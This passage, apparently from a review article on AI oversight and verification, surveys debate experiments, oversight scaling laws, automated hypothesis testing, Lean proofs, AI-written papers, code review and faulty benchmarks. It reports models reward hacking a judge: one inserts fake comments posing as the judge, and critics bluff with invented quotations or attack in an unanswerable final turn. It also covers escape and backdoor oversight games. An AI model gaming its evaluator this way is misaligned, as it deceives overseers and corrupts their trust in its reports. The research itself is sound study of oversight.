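| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
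| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the miss rate was 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower than with consultancy, while the false-refutation rate was about the same. So the critic gave the judge something to check, such as an input on which the program failed or a grid that contradicted the proposed rule, rather than only making the judge more suspicious.

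Elasky and colleagues think this works only if the critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees the answer alone, and the judge checks what the critic says. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. In the other two, the critic was no better than the unaided judge, within the margin of error, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection rather than checking it.

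The debating models were all better at checking answers than at producing them. They solved 60 to 74 percent of the problems but classified 76 to 91 percent of the answers correctly. This seems to support Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation, though the comparison favors evaluation, because a checker that accepts every answer is right as often as the solver is. The two unsuccessful pairs had this advantage too, but it did not help their judges.

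Rebuttals made almost no difference to the verdicts. In the successful pairs, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate 94 to 99 percent of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that showing a judge one independent critique helps, but weak evidence that the long debates in the theorems would.

Five pairs are also too few to establish a rule. A simpler prompt for the judge reduced the first pair's gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points. The successful pairs were the more capable ones, so general ability may explain the pattern just as well as the two conditions do. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports gains in mathematics too and describes the condition as a capability threshold for the judge. Irving and Askell suspected in 2019 that human judges would have such a threshold.

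As a useful side effect of the debates, the critics' arguments on another set of programming problems exposed cases where the tests did not match the written task, even though the tests were supposed to supply the known answers.

### Training debaters against a fixed judge

Elasky and colleagues measured a judge's verdicts on models that had not been trained against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did train models against a judge, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model's verdicts replace people's ratings. "Reward hacking" means earning a high score by exploiting errors in the scoring, and judge hacking is one form of it.

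The task was competition mathematics. One model, of the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to play both roles.

1. As Alice, it solved a problem and gave a final answer.
2. As Bob, it wrote a critique of Alice's solution, with a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed the same throughout, read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right.
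4. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest.

In the baseline, the judge read Alice's solution without a critique. For comparison, another run rewarded Alice according to the known answers, which the other runs used only for measurement.

To detect exploitation, Kenton and colleagues tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. If *p* is the share of answers that are correct, *q* the share the judge accepts, and *J* again one minus the two error rates, then

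MCC = *J* √(*p*(1 − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)))

A learner that improves honestly can earn more reward without making the judge less accurate. In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while the correlation fell, and eventually her accuracy fell too. With a critic, the correlation lasted much longer, and her accuracy stayed near its peak.

Peak accuracy on new problems was similar across the three methods, at 72.6 percent in the baseline, 74.7 percent with debate and 77.3 percent with the known answers. Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between the other two. Kenton and colleagues reasonably consider the stability more important than the two extra points. Developers without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop the baseline.

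However, the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Slower learning would also delay exploitation, so the critic may not account for all of the delay.

In the baseline transcripts, Alice learned to insert comments into her solutions that pretended to come from the judge or from Bob. About 90 percent of her solutions contained such comments by 30 percent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 percent. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A human judge would probably not be fooled by a fake comment saying that the solution had been accepted. The trick shows that training can produce extreme attempts to exploit a judge, but the tricks that work on people would look different, and a critic might be worse at countering them.

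Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. He often pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but late in training he rarely did, because he got more reward by objecting. Without a word limit, his critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. The limit stopped this, but it also leaves an honest critic less room to explain a subtle error.

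Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to under 50 words. Bob now bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the question. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable, and her accuracy was nearly as high as with the normal judge and no reply. Rebuttals may therefore matter in training with a weak judge, even though they changed few verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' experiment.

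Kenton and colleagues also tested separately whether Bob could learn to recognize the truth and whether he could learn to convince a judge of it. They kept Alice fixed and trained Bob with the known answers. He learned to classify her solutions well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. An honest expert could have the same difficulty with a stubborn or erratic human judge.

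Some simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster exploitation than the baseline did, which is worrying because human raters usually make such comparisons. Critics that were not trained alongside Alice did no better than having no critic.

### Better answers from worse verdicts

Wells and others (2026) ran a similar experiment in which the judge did get worse. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, on easier mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the judge rejected a growing share of the correct ones. The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly. In longer debates, it would first agree with a solution and then attack it in the final turn, when nobody could reply.

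Training improved the answers even though the verdicts it relied on were getting worse. The critic's trick mainly increased false refutations, which in the theory of Rad and colleagues only slow learning down as long as *J* stays above zero. A correct solution can still be more likely to win than a wrong one, even if both usually lose. But the same judge would be nearly useless to a person who wanted to know whether a particular solution was right.

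Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the experiments to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and others limited the length of their model's reasoning to leave room for improvement, because it could solve most of its problems at the start.

How much a learner can gain by deception also depends on how difficult the problems are. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that models trained against judges without reference answers became more convincing without becoming more correct. Zhou gives one minus the model's accuracy as an upper bound on the gap between apparent and real success, since a judge can wrongly accept only wrong answers. A model that is right 95 percent of the time can therefore appear at most five points better than it is, while one that is right 30 percent of the time can appear up to 70 points better. The same pattern appeared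 without any training when the judge picked the best of several answers. Good results on problems a model has nearly mastered are therefore weak evidence about the hard ones, where people would most need a reliable judge.

### How oversight fares as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how an overseer's chances fall as the other side becomes more capable. They borrowed Elo ratings from chess. If the overseer has a rating of *G* in a particular game and its opponent a rating of *H*, the overseer wins with probability

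1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

With equal ratings, the chance is 50 percent. An overseer 400 points behind wins about 9 percent of the time.

One study had many pairs of models play four games and gave each model one rating as overseer and another as opponent. The study then plotted these ratings against the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena and fitted lines to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a model rated 400 points higher on Chatbot Arena.

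| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help find a secret enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

In debate, a judge who tosses a coin picks the right side half of the time, so an estimate of 51.7 percent means that the judge has learned almost nothing from the debate. That estimate is much higher than those for the other games, but random play almost never wins those games.

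The fitted lines give a more hopeful picture of debate. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the code game, attackers gained more from added capability than overseers did, but only because more of their hidden functions worked. Working functions from stronger attackers were no harder to detect than those from weaker ones.

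The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so a chain helps only if the game favours the overseer. If skill at the game rises point for point with general ability and the overseer has no built-in advantage, a single step across a gap of 400 points succeeds 9 percent of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24 percent of the time each, so both succeed 6 percent of the time. If the overseer instead has a built-in advantage of 400 points, the single step succeeds 50 percent of the time and both smaller steps succeed 58 percent of the time.

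These percentages are extrapolations from fitted lines, and the models were playing roles assigned by a prompt. Chatbot Arena ratings are also based on which answers people prefer, so they partly measure how well a model pleases people. The figures are better for comparing types of oversight than for predicting how often a given type would fail.

### Statistical tests designed by a model

A model can also look for refutations itself, without a debate. In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe POPPER, a system that does this. It is unrelated to Cropper and Morel's program, which is also named after the philosopher. The system takes a hypothesis in ordinary language, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", and tests it against large collections of data.

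POPPER tries to refute the opposite claim, the null hypothesis that the gene has no such effect. One model proposes something that should be true if the null hypothesis is true, such as that the gene's activity is unrelated to that of genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. A check then discards proposals that don't follow from the null hypothesis. Another model writes and runs the analysis and reports a *p*-value, which is small when the data would be surprising under the null hypothesis.

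Someone who keeps running tests until one succeeds will eventually "confirm" almost anything. POPPER prevents this by converting each *p*-value into a score, called an e-value, and multiplying the scores. One suitable conversion is

*e* = 0.5 / √*p*

If the null hypothesis is true, a score of this kind averages at most 1, like the payout on a one-dollar bet that is fair or worse. A gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only such bets has at most a 10 percent chance of ever reaching ten dollars. POPPER therefore accepts the original hypothesis if the product of its scores reaches 10, and it can stop at any point without raising the risk of wrongly accepting it above 10 percent.

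For ZAP70, the first test gave *p* = 1 and a score of 0.5. The second gave *p* = 0.0088 and raised the product of the scores to 2.67. The third produced no *p*-value. The fourth gave *p* = 0.00047 and brought the product to 30.78, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

To measure missed errors, Huang and colleagues shuffled the data so that no real relationships remained. POPPER still accepted 8 to 10 percent of the hypotheses, close to the intended limit. In the original data, it accepted 58 to 64 percent of the true hypotheses. When Huang and colleagues removed the check on whether a test follows from the null hypothesis, the share of false interleukin-2 hypotheses that POPPER accepted rose from 8 to 34 percent. With a weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5, that share was 78 percent.

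Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians also did the interleukin-2 task. Their error rates were similar to POPPER's, though a sizeable difference could go undetected in a group this small. POPPER was 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many tests.

The guarantee limits errors due to chance, but not errors in reasoning. Two genes can be active together because a third controls both, so a correlation does not refute the claim that one has no effect on the other. This is another example of Duhem's problem. Shuffled data can't reveal such mistakes, because shuffling removes the misleading correlations along with the real ones. Three of the researchers rated 90 proposed tests and judged that 77 percent followed strongly enough from the null hypothesis, while the model that does this check passed 85 percent. The most common cause of failure was misreading a *p*-value, which accounted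 for 36 percent of the errors.

### One planted flaw between two proposals

Judging whether an experiment would support its conclusion is the kind of fuzzy task that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) gave such a task a known answer by having a model rewrite part of each experiment description, taken from published machine-learning papers, to introduce one flaw. The flawed version might give one method more tuning than its rival, or let it use data reserved for the final test. The median description was about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changed 2 percent of the text.

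The models had to choose the sounder of the two versions. Each pair appeared twice, once in each order, and a model got credit only if it chose the original both times. Guessing would score 25 percent. On 1,858 pairs, Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9 percent, among the best results. The older Opus 4.6 scored 43 percent, although it was right about 66 percent of the time when each order was scored separately, so in about 46 percent of the pairs it must have switched its choice when the order changed.

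When Opus 4.6 was right in only one order of the two texts, its explanation for the right answer identified the planted flaw 92 percent of the time, according to another model that knew the flaw. This suggests that those answers were not just lucky guesses, and that the model could recognise a flaw in one order but fail to act on it in the other. In one example, a model called the exclusion of failed cases a red flag in one order and praised the same exclusion in the other. Models usually did better when they read the original first.

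The judge models also accepted flaws that came with reassuring details. One preferred a design that leaked information because its description disclosed the leak. Another trusted a flawed procedure because it followed common practice.

The scores need some adjustment before they can be read as error rates. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that some of the models found easy, so the remaining pairs are harder than a typical sample. Human validators trained in computer science also estimated that only 86 percent of the pairs were valid, which means even a perfect judge might not score far above that. But the task was easier than reviewing a real proposal in one respect. The models knew that one of two nearly identical texts was worse and could compare them line by line, while a reviewer has no sound version for comparison and doesn't know whether there is a flaw to find.

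## Evidence from research, code and benchmarks

When people review research, proofs or code as part of their jobs, no experimenter controls how long they spend or what help they get. Their work therefore shows what they catch and what they leave unread, but rarely why.

### Two papers and the experts who rejected them

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, web access, graphics processors for experiments and $3,000 to spend on the model. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if they were NeurIPS submissions.

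One question was whether developers can control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate because the new data differ from the old. The agents did nearly all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the experts scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

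Viet Nguyen reviewed the paper on tables. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, seen them fail, and concluded that no such signal could work, which Nguyen called a "proof by example" fallacy. He also noticed that the main text and the appendix described different procedures for the alarm, and that both procedures had already appeared in earlier papers. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, objected that the agent had picked its five traits by hand and that its measure might be circular, because the agent had trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait largely by counting words typical of it.

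No program could have checked most of these objections. Nguyen knew from his own work that the agent's signals don't help, and he knew the papers whose ideas the alarm repeated. Kirgis and colleagues say that grading this deep takes days and needs experts on the exact question, so they could study only two papers. Leike estimates that ordinary NeurIPS reviewers spend only a few hours each.

The agents also had AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance, and in its final reviews it identified many of the faults that the experts found. But it listed the serious ones among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying another approach. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this reviewer may reject everything. Both papers were bad, so the study can't measure false refutations.

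The experts who judged the papers knew that an AI had written them, and had already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made their verdicts harsher. Still, the faults they named are specific enough for others to check. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw many of the same failures.

Two cases are enough to show that experts can refute a bad machine-written paper in their own specialty. These papers were fairly easy to refute because they were hard to read, exceeded the page limit and, in one case, drew a sweeping conclusion from a few failures. An expert might do much worse with a polished paper that has one subtle flaw, especially if developers had trained the agent that wrote it on reviewers' verdicts.

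Ordinary peer review is a weaker test because a developer can submit many papers and report only the accepted ones. With enough attempts, even a bad paper is likely to be accepted.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

In mathematics, a program can do much of the refuter's work if somebody writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, which is widely used and comes with a proof checker.

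1. Somebody writes the claim as a formal statement and defines every term that the language's library doesn't already contain.
2. Somebody, often a model, writes a proof that derives the statement from axioms and earlier theorems.
3. A small program called the kernel checks every step and accepts the proof only if each one follows from what came before.

The Lean kernel only has to check the proof, and a confident tone or impressive layout doesn't affect the result. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a step, so a reader has to check that none remain. The reader also has to check the axioms, since an author could add the desired conclusion as one. Quartz reported that the Lean files for ten results OpenAI published in August 2026 contained no "sorry".

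But the kernel can't determine whether the formal statement says what the author claims. Take Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have tried to prove since the eighteenth century. It says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose that someone makes a small mistake in writing it down:

- Intended statement: for every even number *n* greater than 2, there are numbers *p* and *q* such that *p* and *q* are prime and *p* + *q* = *n*.
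- Formal statement: for every even number *n* greater than 2, there are numbers *p* and *q* such that if *p* and *q* are prime, then *p* + *q* = *n*.

Choosing 4 for both *p* and *q* proves the formal statement for every *n*. Since 4 isn't prime, the "if" part is false, and in logic an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, but the proof doesn't help settle Goldbach's conjecture.

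A person can catch the mistake by testing the statement as they would any other conjecture. The proof never uses the assumption that *n* is even, so it would also work for 11. But 11 is not the sum of two primes, so the formal statement can't mean what its author intended.

Checking the statement is easy when it fits on one line and uses familiar terms. But a research result may depend on dozens of new definitions, and a mistake in any of them can make the theorem trivial or change what it is about. The human refuter still has much less to judge than before, because the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof. The checker should preferably be someone other than the person making the claim. For the August results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company helped to formalise the proofs and takes responsibility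 for their correctness.

### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families, which may each contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, and a solution to an operator algebra problem open since the 1940s.

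Lean has checked only some of these results. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counts 162 manuscripts verified in Lean, or 22 percent. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports about 42 percent for the main results. The two figures are compatible, since 42 percent of 372 main results would be about 156. A reader or another model therefore has to find any errors in more than half of the main results. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

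The first corrections came within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 more. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that the revisions concerned proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. A proof checker would reject a step with the wrong sign, but it would not detect a wrong citation or an extra hypothesis that makes a theorem weaker than its title suggests.

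Of the 722 papers, 17 (2.4 percent) were withdrawn or revised. That isn't an error rate, because it depends on how many papers anyone had read closely, and experts can't examine 722 in a day. Experts often need months or years to review a major result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A panel of mathematicians had advised OpenAI on the release but did not endorse the findings.

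Some readers could not understand a paper well enough to look for errors in it. 24 Канал's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* relays Melissa Lee's account of a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on a problem that had long interested him. He found it so hard to follow that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal referee. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about another of the results, it called that result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit.

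Rejecting a proof because it is unreadable, or a claim because it is surprising, does not refute it, because neither objection identifies a false step. A journal has good reasons to reject an unreadable proof, but the theorem may still be true. A model that dismisses every surprising claim will often be right, but it will also dismiss real breakthroughs.

An earlier test shows why machine proofs need checking. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge with ten research problems. The Sociable reported that models including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two survived expert review. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an in-house model's attempts at the same problems and acknowledges that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

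Models have improved a lot since then, so each remaining error takes longer to find. Suppose an expert needs three days to check a proof and never misses an error. If eight proofs in ten are wrong, the expert finds an error about every four days. If one in a hundred is wrong, finding an error takes 300 days on average, and an expert who has found nothing for months may start reading less carefully.

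### Conjectures that a simulator can test

Checking is much easier when a conjecture describes something that a computer can run. In *At the Limits of Computability*, Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) applied Google's Gemini models to the busy beaver problem, which concerns Turing machines. These are very simple computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. The problem is to find the most steps that a machine with a given number of internal states can take on a blank tape before it stops. The answer for five states is 47,176,870. The answer for six is unknown, partly because researchers can't tell whether about 1,100 of the machines ever stop.

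The system looks for short rules that summarise many steps of a machine. One of the machines, Antihydra, repeatedly returns to a tape with a block of *a* ones, a zero, and a block of *b* ones. From a record of these moments, the model conjectured two rules:

- If *b* is even, so that *b* = 2*k*, the next pair of block lengths is (*a* + 2, 3*k* + 2).
- If *b* is odd, so that *b* = 2*k* + 1, the next pair is (*a* − 1, 3*k* + 3).

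The first rule correctly takes (2, 8) to (4, 14). But for (0, 9), the second rule gives a block of −1 ones, which is impossible. This case was missing from the record, and it might not come up in billions of steps. The model can use a simulator to start the machine from any tape, though, and the machine halts when started from (0, 9). The model therefore adds a third rule, that the machine halts if *a* is 0 and *b* is odd.

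The system actively searches for refutations, as Popper recommended, using a simulator that computes what actually happens. Dos Santos and colleagues describe the tool as essential. The system discards any conjecture that disagrees with even one recorded or simulated case, then tries to prove the rest in Lean.

The formal stage also has a safeguard against proving the wrong statement. If a proof fails, agents may change the rules, for instance by adding a condition the conjecture left out, but they may not change the definition of the Turing machine or the tape from which the rules start. They must prove every rule for that machine, and that the starting tape and every tape the rules produce either halt the machine or fall under another rule. Any set of rules that passes describes the machine correctly, even if it looks nothing like the first conjecture. People therefore need to check only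 the fixed parts and the form of the final theorem.

Dos Santos and colleagues report formal proofs for 26 of the 52 machines that had looked promising. Eleven of these had no previous published analysis, while enthusiasts had already described the other 15 to varying degrees. The researchers say they validated all the final Lean statements by hand, but a note to their list of results marks some of the 15 as not checked by hand. The proofs also leave the original question open. They show that each of the eleven machines stops if and only if a certain sequence of numbers reaches a certain form, and nobody knows whether it does. The busy beaver community will have to judge whether these number problems are as hard as they look.

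### Twice as many changes to review

A software company can run its programs too, but it rarely has a complete specification to test them against, so it also relies on people reading the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company whose technology chief asked in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

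Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 percent of them as AI-authored. In their main estimate, the researchers link an increase of about 46 percent to developers' own use of AI, though the developers chose when and how much to use it. Because the company had also grown, total pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers rose by only half.

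| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

People reviewed more pull requests in absolute terms. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards, and the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Both before and after, about half of all pull requests received a human approval without any comment, which doesn't show how carefully the person read the code, if at all.

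He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six points. The share of pull requests that revert, or undo, an earlier change declined slightly. A revert happens only if a faulty change gets past review, somebody later notices the fault, and the team decides to undo the change instead of repairing it, so the decline does not show that reviewers, human or automated, were still catching the errors.

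Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 changes are faulty. In one year, reviewers miss 40 of them, and developers later notice 20 of those and revert ten. The next year, reviewers miss 80. Developers know the code less well because they have read less of it, so they notice only 20 of the 80 and again revert ten. The revert rate is one percent in both years, but the number of unnoticed faults per 1,000 changes rises from 20 to 60. If the number of changes also triples, from 1,000 to 3,000, the total number of unnoticed faults rises from 20 to 180.

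These numbers are invented, and the study doesn't show that this happened. He and colleagues also checked whether developers opened a bug fix soon after an AI-authored change more often than they opened a new feature, and found no significant difference. They conclude that there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Without records of the bugs themselves, the researchers couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones.

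There is also some evidence of careful reading. After the company set its target, AI-authored pull requests received about 9 percent more human comments than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. They also took about 20 percent longer between the first human review and merging. The company's main problem seems to have been the volume of AI-written code rather than careless reading. Automated reviewers filled the gap, but the study doesn't measure how many errors they caught. If they miss the same errors as the models that wrote the code, the 84 percent coverage gives less protection than it appears to.

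Other data suggest that light review is common, though not always because of AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 percent of merged open-source pull requests written by people together with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and found that people reviewed about 80 percent of those without detectable AI use. The rate for those with AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared after suitable weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive contributors caused it. Comments per thousand lines fell for all types of pull request, including those without detectable AI use.

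### Tests that reject correct answers

Most of these cases raise the worry that people accept too much. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models, show the opposite error on a large scale. A benchmark refutes answers automatically, but people wrote its tests and answer keys, and a mistake in these can falsely refute every model that answers correctly.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real projects. It is called "Verified" because software developers had already screened the tasks for faults. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of these tasks. At least 59.4 percent of those audited had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

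In a test of this kind, a model might be asked to write a program that recognises leap years, and write a correct one called *is_leap*. The hidden test only accepts a program called *check_leap*, a name that the task never mentions, so the model's program fails. A human reviewer who read the program would see at once that it was right.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because models often failed to solve them. This was sensible, since a task that defeats many capable models is either very hard or broken, but it makes the figure a poor guide to the other 362 tasks. The figure implies that at least 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark, are faulty. It is a share of tasks rather than a false-refutation rate, because a faulty test may reject some correct solutions and accept others.

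The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers the original solution might pass because it calls its program *check_leap*, while a model that works out its own correct solution might fail for using a different name.

FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, also needed correction, even though specialists write its problems for other specialists. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which Epoch AI published in June 2026, describes an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The hardest tier had 50 problems at its launch in 2025 and now has 43.

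If a benchmark's answer key lists 12 when the right answer is 14, the benchmark gives credit to models that answer 12 and none to those that answer 14. When several models independently answer 14, that is a reason to recheck the key. But models often make the same mistakes, so a person or a formal proof still has to settle which answer is right.

Checking only the tasks that models fail will also miss tests that are too lenient. These tests let wrong programs pass, so the tasks look solved and nobody investigates. Checking failures can reveal tests that are too strict, so the resulting corrections will mostly raise models' scores. Finding the lenient tests would require checking a random sample of the answers that passed for errors.
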